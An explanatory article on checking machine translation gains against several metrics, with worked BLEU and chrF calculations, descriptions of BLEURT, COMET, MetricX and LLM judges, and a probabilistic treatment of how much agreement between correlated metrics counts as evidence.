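# Checking translation gains against several metrics: BLEU, chrF, BLEURT and the limits of agreement

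## What the check is and why researchers use it

Machine translation researchers measure progress mostly with metrics, which are programs that score the quality of a translation. A new method may raise a score because it translates better, or only because its output suits that metric. Researchers therefore report the gain under several metrics that work in different ways. A typical set includes BLEU, which counts the words and word sequences that a translation shares with a human one; chrF, which does the same with sequences of characters; and a neural network trained on human ratings, such as BLEURT or COMET. If all the scores rise, the translations are more likely to have improved.

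Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, give a case where the metrics do not all rise. They had one translation model, Tower-v2-7B, translate the same English test set into Chinese in two ways. In greedy decoding, the model writes the most probable next word at each step. In MBR decoding, it generates 20 candidates for each passage, and the output is the candidate that COMET rates closest, on average, to the others.

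| Output | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| Chosen with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 | 39.75 | 40.21 |

The table shows gains on COMET and on MetricX, another neural metric, but BLEURT slips a little, and chrF and BLEU drop by about four points. The COMET gain alone would suggest a clear success. Pombal and colleagues cite an earlier calibration in which people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time when the COMET gap is this large, though they add that the figure is probably too high here because COMET was used to choose the outputs. The table can't show whether the chosen translations are better but worded less like the human reference, or whether choosing by COMET favored features that raise its score without helping readers.

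### Scores, references and human ratings

Evaluation usually involves a source text, a system's translation of it (the output), and a reference translation, usually human, with which a metric compares the output. Kocmi (2022), in the lecture slides *MT Evaluation*, uses the German source "2015 verließ Demandt Borussia, wechselte nach Wehen." The reference is "In 2015, Demandt left Borussia for Wehen." and the output is "In 2015, Demandt left Borussia and moved to Wehen." The output is correct, and if anything closer to the German than the reference is. A surface metric, which counts shared words or characters, still gives it a lower score for "and moved to" because the reference lacks those words. A neural metric compares numerical representations of the texts and can give credit for a paraphrase, but its scores are hard to explain, and it may work poorly for languages or subjects that were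 scarce in its training data. Some neural metrics score the output using only the source, which is called quality estimation (QE).

All these programs are meant to approximate human judgement, which can be collected in several ways. In the simplest, Direct Assessment, a rater gives each passage a number from 0 to 100. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, warned that quick scores from inexperienced raters lose their value as systems improve. They had professional translators mark errors instead, under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The translator highlights each error, gives it a category such as accuracy, fluency or terminology, and grades its severity. A major error adds 5 points and a minor one adds 1, except that a minor punctuation error adds only 0.1. A passage too garbled to analyse gets 25. A system's score is the average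 over its passages, and lower is better.

The choice of raters changed the result. Freitag and colleagues used MQM to re-rate ten English–German entries from the 2020 competition of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. The organisers' ratings had placed one of the three human translations last among the ten, but the MQM ratings placed all three above every machine translation.

MQM needs trained experts, who are expensive and, for some languages, hard to find. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler scheme, ESA, for translators or bilingual speakers. Annotators mark each error as minor or major without categorizing it, then score the whole passage from 0 to 100 with the marked errors in view. One annotator gave 70 to a German version of "I've entered the burrata dimension" in which the verb meant entering something into a form. Under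 MQM, a text twice as long with errors at the same rate receives twice the penalty, which ESA's overall score avoids. In a test on 12 systems and one human translation, ESA put 94.9% of the pairs in the same order as WMT's original MQM ratings, and a new round of MQM with other annotators agreed with them equally often.

Both metrics and people can compare translations at two levels. At system level, researchers average the scores over a test set to see which system is better. A paper that claims progress needs this comparison. At segment level, they compare two translations of a single passage. Averages can hide how often metrics agree on individual passages. In the Chinese example above, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on about 63% of passages, and the conflict between their averages came from roughly a third of the passages.

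BLEU and chrF scores also depend on how they are averaged. Both metrics normally pool their counts over the whole test set before producing one score, which gives long sentences more weight. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, scored each sentence separately and averaged the results. This raised chrF's correlation with MQM from 0.39 to 0.81 on three language pairs from WMT 2023. The chrF scores in two papers may therefore measure rather different things.

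Researchers use metrics instead of human evaluators mainly because human evaluation is expensive. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) reports that WMT's 2025 evaluation took 158 annotators and two months, and that the available annotation software is awkward to set up. Metrics cost almost nothing to run once a reference translation exists, and anyone can recompute them. A team that tests dozens of variants cannot send each one to translators, so it needs a way to make metric scores more trustworthy.

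### How a metric can shape the system it scores

A score is easiest to trust when the metric had no influence on the system, but often it did. Pombal and colleagues call it metric interference when researchers build a system with a metric and then evaluate it with the same metric or a related one. An ordinary evaluation computes M(x, h(x), r), where M is the metric, x the source, h(x) the system's output and r the reference. Under interference, the output also depends on a metric M′, so the evaluation becomes M(x, h(x; M′), r). M′ may be M itself or a different metric that tends to make the same errors.

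This can happen during training, when developers use the metric as a reward and adjust the model until its outputs score higher. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small model that translated English into Central Aymara and back, with BLEURT scoring the resulting English. The model soon produced text with high BLEURT scores, but its Aymara translations' scores collapsed on chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words.

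Filtering the training data with a metric influences a model less strongly. Pombal and colleagues trained copies of Gemma-2B, a small general language model, on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. One copy got a random sample, and each of the others got the pairs that a particular QE metric rated highest. The results below are for English–Chinese, scored with reference-based versions of MetricX and XCOMET.

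| Training data chosen by | BLEU | chrF | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 21.70 | 24.36 | 67.79 | 70.19 | 3.78 |
| CometKiwi | 26.16 | 26.57 | 72.99 | 74.35 | 2.86 |
| XCOMET | 24.16 | 26.13 | 68.54 | 75.27 | 2.97 |
| MetricX | 23.07 | 24.04 | 72.08 | 74.85 | 2.66 |

Filtering seems to have helped, since nearly every score is higher than with random sampling, including BLEU, which was not used to choose the data. But each of the three neural metrics is highest for the model trained on data selected with that metric, so they disagree about which filter is best.

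A metric can also select among finished outputs after training, as COMET did in the opening example. Pombal and colleagues call this direct interference because the metric selects the same text it later scores, and they found stronger distortions with it than with filtering.

The remaining route needs no metric inside the system. Researchers try many variants and keep whichever scores best. Kocmi offers some indirect evidence that this matters, from two years of translation research at Microsoft. BLEU's ranking matched that of human raters in 99.4% of 161 comparisons between a system and its improved successor, but in only 90.7% of 246 comparisons between unrelated systems. COMET stayed at about 98% in both groups. The developers had usually chosen the successors by their BLEU scores, so variants that lowered BLEU tended to drop out before any person rated them. Kocmi infers that some of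 these rejected variants were better. The numbers are not conclusive, because other surface metrics also did better on successive versions, and such metrics may simply be more reliable when two systems are alike.

A held-out metric is one that had no part in training, data selection or output selection. Checking a gain against several metrics mostly means seeing whether held-out metrics also show it. A metric that the team watched throughout development counts as held-out under this definition, even though it had some influence on the work. The check can produce a false pass, where the metrics show a gain that people do not see, or a false alarm, where the metrics fail to show a gain that people do see. With the Chinese translations above, relying on COMET alone risks a false pass, and treating the fall in BLEU as decisive risks a false alarm.

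### What researchers actually report

For a long time, most papers did not make this check. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) searched the main computational linguistics conferences from 2010 to 2020 for papers with "MT" or "translation" in the title. They kept the 769 papers that compared the quality of at least two systems. For each one, they recorded by hand which metrics it used, whether people had judged overall quality, and whether it tested for statistical significance (whether a difference in scores could easily be chance).

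BLEU appeared in 98.8% of the papers and was the only evidence of quality, with no other metric and no human evaluation, in 74.3%. For 2019 and 2020, that second share was 82.1%. Significance testing peaked at 65.0% of papers in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. Human evaluation was rare. Kocmi and *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) both put its share in the survey below 10%, and Zouhar and Kocmi in one place say at most 15%. Researchers had proposed 108 new metrics over the decade, but 89% of them never appeared in a translation paper at these conferences other than the one that introduced them.

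Marie and colleagues also showed how a second metric can expose a misleading BLEU gain. In WMT's 2020 Japanese–English task, the NiuTrans system led the Tohoku-AIP-NTT system by 1.1 BLEU points, a statistically significant margin that many papers would have presented as an advance. Their chrF scores were almost level, with Tohoku very slightly ahead, and the human evaluation ranked Tohoku first. A significance test on BLEU would not have revealed the problem, because the difference in BLEU was real but did not match the raters' judgments.

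Later surveys show slow change. Cavalin and colleagues reviewed 345 translation papers published from 2020 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two of the largest conferences. They found BLEU in 341, COMET in 36, chrF in 30 and BLEURT in 10, so at most ten papers could have used BLEU, chrF and BLEURT together. For *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), Yang, Feldhus and colleagues used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 text-generation papers published between 2020 and 2025. BLEU appeared in 87.4% of the papers solely on translation, where COMET has been the second most common metric since 2022. About 26% of translation papers included some human evaluation, but this count includes human studies of single error types, which Marie and colleagues left out. Zouhar and Kocmi read the 2025 translation papers by hand and found 26 with human evaluation and 55 without, excluding 27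 that did not need it.

The more careful recent papers report several metrics besides BLEU. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) had a model draft up to 1,024 translations and used CometKiwi, a quality-estimation metric, to pick the best one. Because they had used CometKiwi for selection, they left it out of the evaluation and reported BLEU, chrF++, Remedy, MetricX and XCOMET. With a 7-billion-parameter model on English–Chinese, going from one draft to 1,024 raised XCOMET from 73.6 to 79.1 and improved Remedy and MetricX, but BLEU rose only from 35.2 to 35.4. XCOMET is related to CometKiwi, so its large rise is weaker evidence of better translation than it appears.

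Four bilingual annotators therefore also rated English–Japanese outputs under ESA, 50 passages for each model size, and the 7-billion model's average rose from 44.7 to 67.4. The sample is small, but the difference is very large and suggests that BLEU and chrF++ can understate this sort of gain. For English–Icelandic, the neural metrics kept rising as the number of drafts grew, while BLEU and chrF++ fell for every model except the largest. The outputs often contained stretches of unrelated languages such as Chinese, so in this case the lower BLEU and chrF++ scores reflected a real fault.

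Some developers have since stopped using the older metrics. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026), a November report on a family of translation models, scores general translation with two LLM judges, which are large language models prompted to rate a translation. The main results table has no BLEU, chrF or BLEURT. One judge, GEMBA, runs on an OpenAI model. The other, Tencent's own TransRubric, averages the ratings of two models, one of which, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, is also among the systems under test. In its slower "thinking" mode, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranks first under TransRubric, with 94.1, and fourth under GEMBA, with 82.7, a fraction of a point behind the leaders. Pombal and colleagues note that language models tend to favour the output of their own family. The lower GEMBA ranking gives readers a reason to consider whether this happened here, although the model may well deserve first place.

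## How BLEU, chrF and BLEURT produce their scores

BLEU and chrF are short formulas that anyone can work out on paper, while BLEURT is a neural network that only a computer can run. One sentence is enough to show how the two formulas work and where they go wrong. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, give the German sentence *Der Ausbruch sei "mit Ansage" gekommen*, which reports someone's view that an outbreak came with plenty of warning. They list three English versions:

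| Version | Translation |
|---|---|
| Machine | The outbreak came "with announcement". |
| Human A | The outbreak occurred "predictably". |
| Human B | The outbreak happened "on cue." |

The machine version comes from beam search, a decoding method that keeps several of the most probable partial translations and outputs the most probable complete one it finds. This version translates "mit Ansage" word for word, which makes little sense in English. Both human versions are correct, but "outbreak" is the only content word they share. The translation model assigned both a much lower probability than its own version because they use rarer wording.

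The calculations below use human A as the reference and score the other two versions against it. A good metric should give human B the higher score.

### BLEU

Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002. It measures precision, the share of the output's n-grams (single words and sequences of two, three and four words) that also occur in the reference.

The software first has to split the text into units, called tokens. The rule used here is "13a", the WMT standard, which separates punctuation from words. Capital letters stay as they are. The reference then has seven tokens: The, outbreak, occurred, an opening quotation mark, predictably, a closing quotation mark and a full stop. The machine output and human B have eight tokens each. The matches are:

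| N-gram length | Machine | Human B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| 2 | 2 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| 3 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Both outputs share "The", "outbreak", two quotation marks and the full stop with the reference, so three of the five matching tokens are punctuation. BLEU counts an n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, a rule called clipping. If an output contained "outbreak" three times, only one would count.

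BLEU combines the four precisions, p₁ to p₄, in a geometric mean and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Papers usually multiply the BLEU score by 100. BLEU includes a brevity penalty (BP) because an output could otherwise get high precision by leaving things out. The two-word output "The outbreak", for example, would match the reference perfectly both as single words and as a pair. For an output of c tokens and a reference of r tokens, BP is 1 when c is at least r, and exp(1 − r/c) when c is smaller. With two tokens against a reference of seven, BP is about 0.08. An output that is too long gets no separate penalty, but its extra words lower the precision.

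In the worked example both outputs are longer than the reference, so BP is 1. The difficulty is the zeros. A geometric mean is zero if any of its parts is zero, so both outputs would score 0. This rarely happens over a whole test set, where some sentence nearly always contains a matching four-word sequence, but it is common with single short sentences. Software therefore replaces the zeros with small positive values, which is called smoothing. Freitag and colleagues use add-one smoothing for single sentences. In its usual form, it adds 1 to both the matches and the totals for every length above one:

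- Machine: (5/8 × 3/8 × 1/7 × 1/6)^(1/4) = 0.273, or 27.3
- Human B: (5/8 × 2/8 × 1/7 × 1/6)^(1/4) = 0.247, or 24.7

BLEU scores the wrong translation higher because of where the full stop is placed. The machine output and the reference both put it after the closing quotation mark, while human B puts it before, as is usual in American English. If human B's full stop were outside the quotation mark, the two scores would be identical. The scores also depend on the smoothing method. The default in SacreBLEU, the most widely used BLEU software, counts the first zero as half a match and the next as a quarter, which gives 16.5 and 13.9 for the same two sentences.

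Cavalin and colleagues use a simplified BLEU with only one n-gram precision to show why pooling the counts over a test set gives long sentences more weight. If sentence i has mᵢ matches among wᵢ n-grams, pooling gives Σmᵢ / Σwᵢ, while averaging the sentence scores gives the mean of mᵢ/wᵢ. If a 5-word sentence has 4 matching words and a 45-word sentence has 9, the pooled precision is 13/50, or 26%, but the average of the two sentence scores is 50%. BLEU also pools the lengths for the brevity penalty, so an overlong translation of one sentence can make up for missing text in another. Only 10 of the 345 papers in their survey stated whether they pooled counts or averaged sentence scores.

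Other settings also change the BLEU score. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored the output of one WMT 2017 system under several common ways of preparing the text. The scores differed by about one point on average, and by 1.8 points for German–English, more than the improvement many papers report. Adding a second reference raised the same system's English–Finnish score from 22.04 to 25.25, because an n-gram could now match either reference. To deal with this problem, Post released SacreBLEU, which applies its own tokenisation to both the output and the reference and prints a record of the settings that authors can copy into their papers.

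Tokenisation can matter even more with unusual text. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an example with glosses, written labels for the signs of a sign language. Many of these labels end in an asterisk. The 13a rule splits the asterisks off as separate tokens, which then match one another. The same translated sentence scores 25.61 with this rule and 10.18 without it.

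### chrF

chrF, which Maja Popović introduced in 2015, counts character sequences of every length from one to six. It normally ignores spaces, so a sequence can run from one word into the next. It also measures recall, the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output, as well as precision. Recall does the job of BLEU's brevity penalty, since an output that leaves out part of the reference can't match it.

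Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, averages the six precisions into P and the six recalls into R, and combines them as follows:

chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The parameter β in chrF sets how much recall counts relative to precision. With the standard value of 2, recall counts twice as much as precision, and the formula becomes 5PR / (4P + R).

The example text needs no tokenisation beyond deleting the spaces, which leaves 33 characters in the reference, 34 in the machine output and 27 in human B's translation.

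| Sequence length | Total in reference | Machine: matches / total | Human B: matches / total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 23 / 34 | 22 / 27 |
| 2 | 32 | 11 / 33 | 13 / 26 |
| 3 | 31 | 9 / 32 | 10 / 25 |
| 4 | 30 | 8 / 31 | 8 / 24 |
| 5 | 29 | 7 / 30 | 7 / 23 |
| 6 | 28 | 6 / 29 | 6 / 22 |

The machine output has an average precision of 33.2% and an average recall of 34.2%, which gives a chrF of 34.0. Human B's averages are 43.8% and 35.3%, which give 36.7. Human B, the correct translation, therefore scores higher, but for reasons unrelated to its correctness. It is shorter, so its matches make up a larger share of its text, and "happened" ends in the same two letters as "occurred". Every match of four or more characters in either output comes from "The outbreak".

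The main advantage of chrF is that it gives credit for partial matches between words. BLEU treats "announce" and "announced" as unrelated words, while chrF gives credit for the eight letters they share. This helps most in languages such as Russian or Finnish, where a word can take many endings. chrF also avoids most disputes over tokenisation, which is useful for Chinese because it is written without spaces between words.

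If developers use chrF to tune a system, the value of β affects the length of its translations, because a higher β penalizes extra text less relative to missing text. Popović found that chrF agreed with human ratings about equally well with β set to 2 or 3, and less well with β set to 1. She chose 2, partly because another team had found that tuning with β = 3 produced sentences that were too long.

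chrF++ adds single words and pairs of words to the six character lengths, and averages all eight precisions and all eight recalls. Popović had noticed that word-based scores were often much too low for translations that people rated highly, and that sequences of three and four words caused most of the problem. One changed word can break up to four of the four-word sequences around it. She also suspected that chrF was sometimes slightly too generous, and short word sequences corrected for this without bringing back the harsh scores. Her tests covered only translation into English and Russian, and for Russian, adding single words alone worked slightly better than adding pairs too.

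### BLEURT

BLEURT also compares an output with a reference, but learns how to do so from examples. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) built the original English version in three stages.

They began with BERT, a language model that had learned to fill in missing words in a large collection of English text. BERT reads the reference x and the output x̃ together and produces a vector, v, which is a list of numbers that represents the pair. A final layer turns this vector into a single score:

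ŷ = W × v + b

Here ŷ is the predicted rating, and the network learns W and b during training. At this point BERT has learned much about English but nothing about translation quality.

Sellam and colleagues next gave the network preliminary training on artificial examples. They made about 6.5 million altered versions of 1.8 million Wikipedia passages by having BERT replace some of the words, translating passages into another language and back, and deleting words at random. People had not rated these pairs of original and altered passages, so the network learned to predict nine signals that a computer could calculate. Three came from existing metrics: BLEU, ROUGE (another word-overlap metric) and BERTScore, which compares words by their BERT vectors. Four estimated how likely each sentence was to result from translating the other into French or German and back. One gave the probabilities that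 the original sentence implied the altered one, contradicted it or did neither, and the last recorded whether round-trip translation had produced the altered version.

In the last stage, training on human ratings from WMT adjusted the network's parameters to reduce the average squared difference between the predicted rating ŷ and the human rating y. The trained network outputs one number for each pair of sentences, and a system's score is the average over the test set.

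BLEURT needed the warm-up because human ratings were scarce. *Evaluating Natural Language Generation with BLEURT* (Sellam and Parikh, 2020) puts the largest public collection at about 260,000 ratings, all for news text. A metric trained only on those may fail on other subjects, or on systems better than the ones people had rated. To test the second problem, better systems, Sellam and colleagues trained BLEURT mostly on poor translations and tested it mostly on good ones. Its agreement with human ratings soon fell below BLEU's without the warm-up, but with it, this happened only in the most extreme case, which left about 12% of the original training examples.

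The original BLEURT was not entirely independent of BLEU, since part of its training consisted of predicting BLEU scores. The influence was probably small, because the final stage trained the network on human ratings. When Sellam and colleagues tested the training signals separately, those from BLEU and ROUGE made BLEURT slightly worse. They kept both in case they were useful for other tasks.

Later versions dropped this warm-up. In *Learning to Evaluate Translation Beyond English*, Sellam, Pu and colleagues (2020) found no clear benefit from it in early multilingual experiments, and instead trained a multilingual version of BERT directly on ratings in all the available languages. BLEURT-20, the version Google recommends, builds on RemBERT, a larger multilingual model. According to the project's documentation page *BLEURT Checkpoints*, BLEURT-20 was trained on about 430,000 rated pairs from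 WMT and 160,000 artificial ones. In some of the artificial pairs, the output was identical to the reference, and in others it consisted of random tokens.

A random output should score about 0 on BLEURT and a perfect one about 1, though scores can fall outside that range, and many papers multiply them by 100. Scores from different versions of BLEURT are not comparable. In experiments by Freitag and colleagues, the same English–German beam-search output scored 26.8 with one version and 71.6 with the next.

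BLEURT's score does not cleanly separate meaning from fluency. According to Google Research's documentation, most of the human raters judged whether a translation expressed the meaning of the reference. In practice, their answers also varied with how fluent the text was. BLEURT-20 also cuts off any text beyond 512 tokens, counting the reference and output together, so an error near the end of a long passage may not affect the score.

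Nobody can calculate a BLEURT score by hand, because RemBERT has 579 million parameters. Scoring a thousand pairs takes about 80 minutes on an ordinary processor or 4 minutes on a graphics processor. BLEURT also produces no list of matches like the one that revealed the misplaced full stop above.

BLEURT outperformed BLEU and chrF on a full test set. Freitag and colleagues scored a second human translation and the beam-search output against the same English–German reference. The human translation scored lower than the beam-search output on BLEU (31.5 vs. 34.3) and chrF (60.9 vs. 62.5), but higher on BLEURT (75.6 vs. 71.6). Professional translators using MQM also rated the human translation higher.

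### COMET, MetricX, quality estimation and LLM judges

COMET works much like BLEURT, but it reads the source as well as the output and the reference. In principle, it can therefore credit "on cue" as a translation of "mit Ansage" even when the reference has "predictably". *Learning Compact Metrics for MT* (Pu, Chung et al., 2021) reports that COMET builds on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model about the same size as BLEURT-20's RemBERT. COMET's usual versions were trained on Direct Assessment scores collected at WMT, so its training data overlaps with BLEURT's. XCOMET, a later related metric, also marks the words in the output that it classifies as errors.

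MetricX, from Google, can take the source, the reference or both as input. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, built the 2025 version from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, an open language model. They trained it first on Direct Assessment scores, then on a mixture of those and MQM ratings. In the second stage, every example included the source, because the MQM raters had seen the source but no reference. The training data also contained artificial examples of faults that are rare in the WMT data, such as missing or added content and fluent sentences unrelated to the source. MetricX predicts an error penalty like that of MQM, so lower scores are better.

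CometKiwi, the QE counterpart of COMET, was also trained on human ratings, and MetricX-25 can work as a QE metric if the user leaves out the reference. Without a reference, a good translation can't lose points for differing from one, and researchers can score translations of text that nobody has translated before. But the score depends entirely on how well the network represents the meaning of the source. The QE metric YiSi-2, which Sellam and colleagues tested alongside BLEURT, needs no ratings for training. It compares vectors for the source and the output directly, and its scores agreed with human ratings much less than those of metrics that had a reference.

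An LLM judge reads written instructions along with the source, the output and sometimes a reference, and returns a score or a list of errors. GEMBA, one of the two judges in Tencent's report, works this way. The underlying model learned from a very wide range of text and tasks, and it needs no training on translation ratings. The judge's scores can change with the wording of the instructions or with an update to the model. Some metrics combine this approach with training on ratings. Juraska and colleagues also trained a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on error annotations by MQM raters. The resulting metric, GemSpanEval, lists the errors in a translation with a category and a severity for each.

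### What each metric can detect

The most serious weakness of counting matches is that it ignores how much a mismatch changes the meaning. Suppose the reference is "The vaccine is not suitable for children." One output replaces "suitable" with "appropriate", which keeps the meaning, and another replaces "not" with "now", which reverses it, yet both match the reference in all but one word.

| Output | BLEU | chrF |
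|---|---|---|
| The vaccine is not appropriate for children. | 50.0 | 71.0 |
| The vaccine is now suitable for children. | 50.0 | 88.9 |

Each output changes one token out of eight and loses the same number of n-gram matches, so BLEU gives them the same score. chrF scores the dangerous one much higher because "now" differs from "not" by a single letter. A neural metric can learn that such a change matters, but its design doesn't guarantee that it will lower the score enough.

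The table below compares the metrics on this and other kinds of difference. The last column covers COMET, MetricX, QE metrics and LLM judges.

| Difference | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT | Metrics that read the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | No credit unless the reference has the same word | Credit only for shared letters | Can give full credit | Can give full credit |
| Word order | Rewards matching runs of up to four words; moving a whole phrase costs little | Rewards matching runs of up to six characters; moving a whole phrase costs very little | Can accept a valid new order | Can accept a valid new order |
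| Inflection | A different ending makes a different word | Partial credit for the shared stem | Depends on training | Depends on training |
| Length | Penalty if the whole output is too short; extra words lower precision | Missing text costs more than extra text | No fixed rule; ignores text beyond its input limit | No fixed rule; MetricX trained on examples of missing and added content |
| One word that reverses the meaning | Costs the same as a harmless change in a similar position | Cost depends on the letters that change | Can lower the score, with no guarantee | Can lower the score, with no guarantee |
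| Mistake in the reference | Rewards copying it | Rewards copying it | No source to check it against | Can check it against the source; QE metrics never read it |

BLEU and chrF count pieces of text of different sizes, but both reward overlap with the wording of one reference. They belong to the same metric family, a group of metrics whose shared design or training data leads them to make similar errors. A paper that reports BLEU, chrF and BLEURT has used three metrics from two families. Adding COMET brings in the source text but does not clearly add a third family, because COMET and BLEURT were both trained on WMT ratings.

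## Why agreement between metrics counts as evidence, and how much

Suppose BLEU, chrF and BLEURT all rise after a change to a translation system. Either the translations are better or all three metrics are wrong in the same direction. The second explanation is unlikely if the metrics' errors have different causes, so in that case their agreement is good evidence of a real gain. The evidence is weaker the more their errors share a cause.

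### A model of the errors

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, take a way of writing this down from educational testing, where an examinee's score equals a true score plus an error. With several metrics, they split each score into factors that the metrics have in common and a part unique to each. A simple version for the change in metric j's score is:

Sⱼ = Q + F + Uⱼ

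Q is the true change in quality, F is an error shared by the metric's family, and Uⱼ is an error specific to the metric. The model puts all scores on one scale and assumes the errors are unrelated to Q. BLEU and chrF have the same F, while BLEURT has a different one. BLEU's sensitivity to tokenisation is part of its U.

Some errors affect more than one family of metrics. A mistranslation in the reference can distort all three scores, and so can an unrepresentative test set. In the model, such errors act like an F that every metric shares.

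Xiao and colleagues also distinguish random errors, which average out over repeated measurements, from systematic ones, which persist. A larger test set reduces random error but doesn't change F. Significance tests have the same limit because they account only for random error.

Agreement between metrics is evidence of a real gain only to the extent that their errors are independent for a given true change in quality. Any two metrics that measure quality even partly will tend to rise and fall together, which is not a problem. Agreement is weaker evidence if, among changes with the same true effect, one metric is more likely to overestimate when another does.

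### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists faced this problem in personality testing. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a test gains support when an independent method gives the same result. They proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. In data from a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings apparently reflected something about the method, perhaps how much the classmates liked the child, more than courtesy.

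Campbell and Fiske treated independence between methods as a matter of degree. Agreement between two very similar methods shows that a measurement is repeatable, while agreement between very different methods is evidence that it measures the right thing. By this standard, a rise in both BLEU and chrF is more like a repeated measurement than a rise in both BLEU and BLEURT is.

The same kind of table can expose shared method effects in text evaluation. Xiao and colleagues examined G-Eval, an LLM judge that scores summaries separately for qualities such as coherence and fluency. With GPT-4 as the judge, the coherence score correlated more strongly with experts' fluency ratings (0.75) than with their coherence ratings (0.65). The separate scores seem to reflect one general impression, so gains on all of them would be weaker evidence than they appear.

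*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) extended Campbell's idea to science in general. A result is robust if several independent ways of finding it lead to the same answer. If each of m ways fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, all m fail with probability pᵐ. Three metrics that each err 20% of the time, independently of one another, would all err 0.8% of the time.

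Wimsatt also described how this reasoning goes wrong. Biologists had published a dozen mathematical models of group selection, in which evolution favours some groups of organisms over others. Nearly all the models predicted that it would rarely matter. Michael Wade then found strong group selection in experiments with flour beetles. When he re-examined the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions that each made group selection look weaker, and every model contained at least three of them. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so a common prejudice doesn't explain the result. Likewise, metrics from competing laboratories can share errors if the laboratories trained them on the same ratings.

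### From agreement to odds

An invented example shows how much independence between metrics is worth. Suppose each metric rises for 80% of real gains and for 20% of false ones, meaning changes that don't improve the translations. The ratio of these probabilities, 80/20 = 4, is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds that a gain is real by this ratio gives the odds after seeing a metric rise. If real and false gains were equally likely beforehand, one rise makes the odds 4 to 1, an 80% probability that the gain is real.

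If three metrics rise and their errors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If the metrics share every error, the first rise guarantees the other two, so they add no evidence and the combined ratio stays at 4.

If the team optimised a metric, its score rises whether or not the translations improve, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it adds no evidence. The two remaining rises give odds of 16 to 1. The last column below shows the result if only one change in ten is a real improvement.

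| All three metrics rise, and ... | Likelihood ratio | Chance the gain is real, from even odds | Chance, if one change in ten is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| their errors are independent | 64 | 98.5% | 88% |
| the team optimised one; the others are independent | 16 | 94% | 64% |
| they share all their errors | 4 | 80% | 31% |

A team that tries dozens of variants, most of them no better than the original, is closer to the last column than to the one before it. The bottom row would also apply if BLEU and chrF shared all their errors and the team had optimised BLEURT, because rises in all three metrics would then count as only one.

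The same arithmetic applies to mixed results. When a metric does not rise, its likelihood ratio is 20/80, or 1/4. If two of three independent metrics rise, the combined ratio is 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4, the same as for a single rise.

Metrics that look different may not be independent enough for their ratios to be multiplied. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon (2017) show that the ratios are sure to multiply only if the pieces of evidence are probabilistically independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. They distinguish this from evidence that rests on different materials or theories, which philosophers had often assumed was enough.

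In their most striking example, half the suspects in a murder inquiry come from La Jolla, a part of San Diego. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, while both figures are 40% among the others. Each clue alone makes it more likely that the murderer is from La Jolla, but the two together make it less likely, because only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others.

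Suppose each of the three metrics rises for 80% of real gains and 20% of false ones. If they miss real gains independently, but any false gain that raises one raises all three, then all three rise for 0.8³, or 51%, of real gains and 20% of false ones. The ratio is about 2.6, so three rises together are weaker evidence than a rise in one metric alone, which has a ratio of 4. If instead the misses are shared and the false rises are independent, the ratio is 0.8/0.2³ = 100. A fault in the translations that raises several scores at once therefore weakens the check most, and comparisons on sound translations may never reveal it.

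Stegenga and Menon add that researchers can seldom confirm either condition. To do so, researchers need to know how the metrics behave on false gains, and they need human ratings to tell which gains are false.

### How many metrics a set is worth

Real metrics fall between full independence and full dependence. A standard formula turns the correlation between their errors into an effective number of independent metrics. If k errors have the same variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives:

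n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With three metrics and r = 0.75, n is 3/2.5, or 1.2. Ten such metrics would count as only 1.3 independent ones, and the maximum for any number of metrics is 1/r, or 1.33. If the correlations differ, r is their mean. For example, if BLEU and chrF had an error correlation of 0.9 and neither correlated with BLEURT, the mean would be 0.3 and the three metrics would count as 1.9. The formula describes how precisely the average score tracks quality, so n can't be used directly in the odds above.

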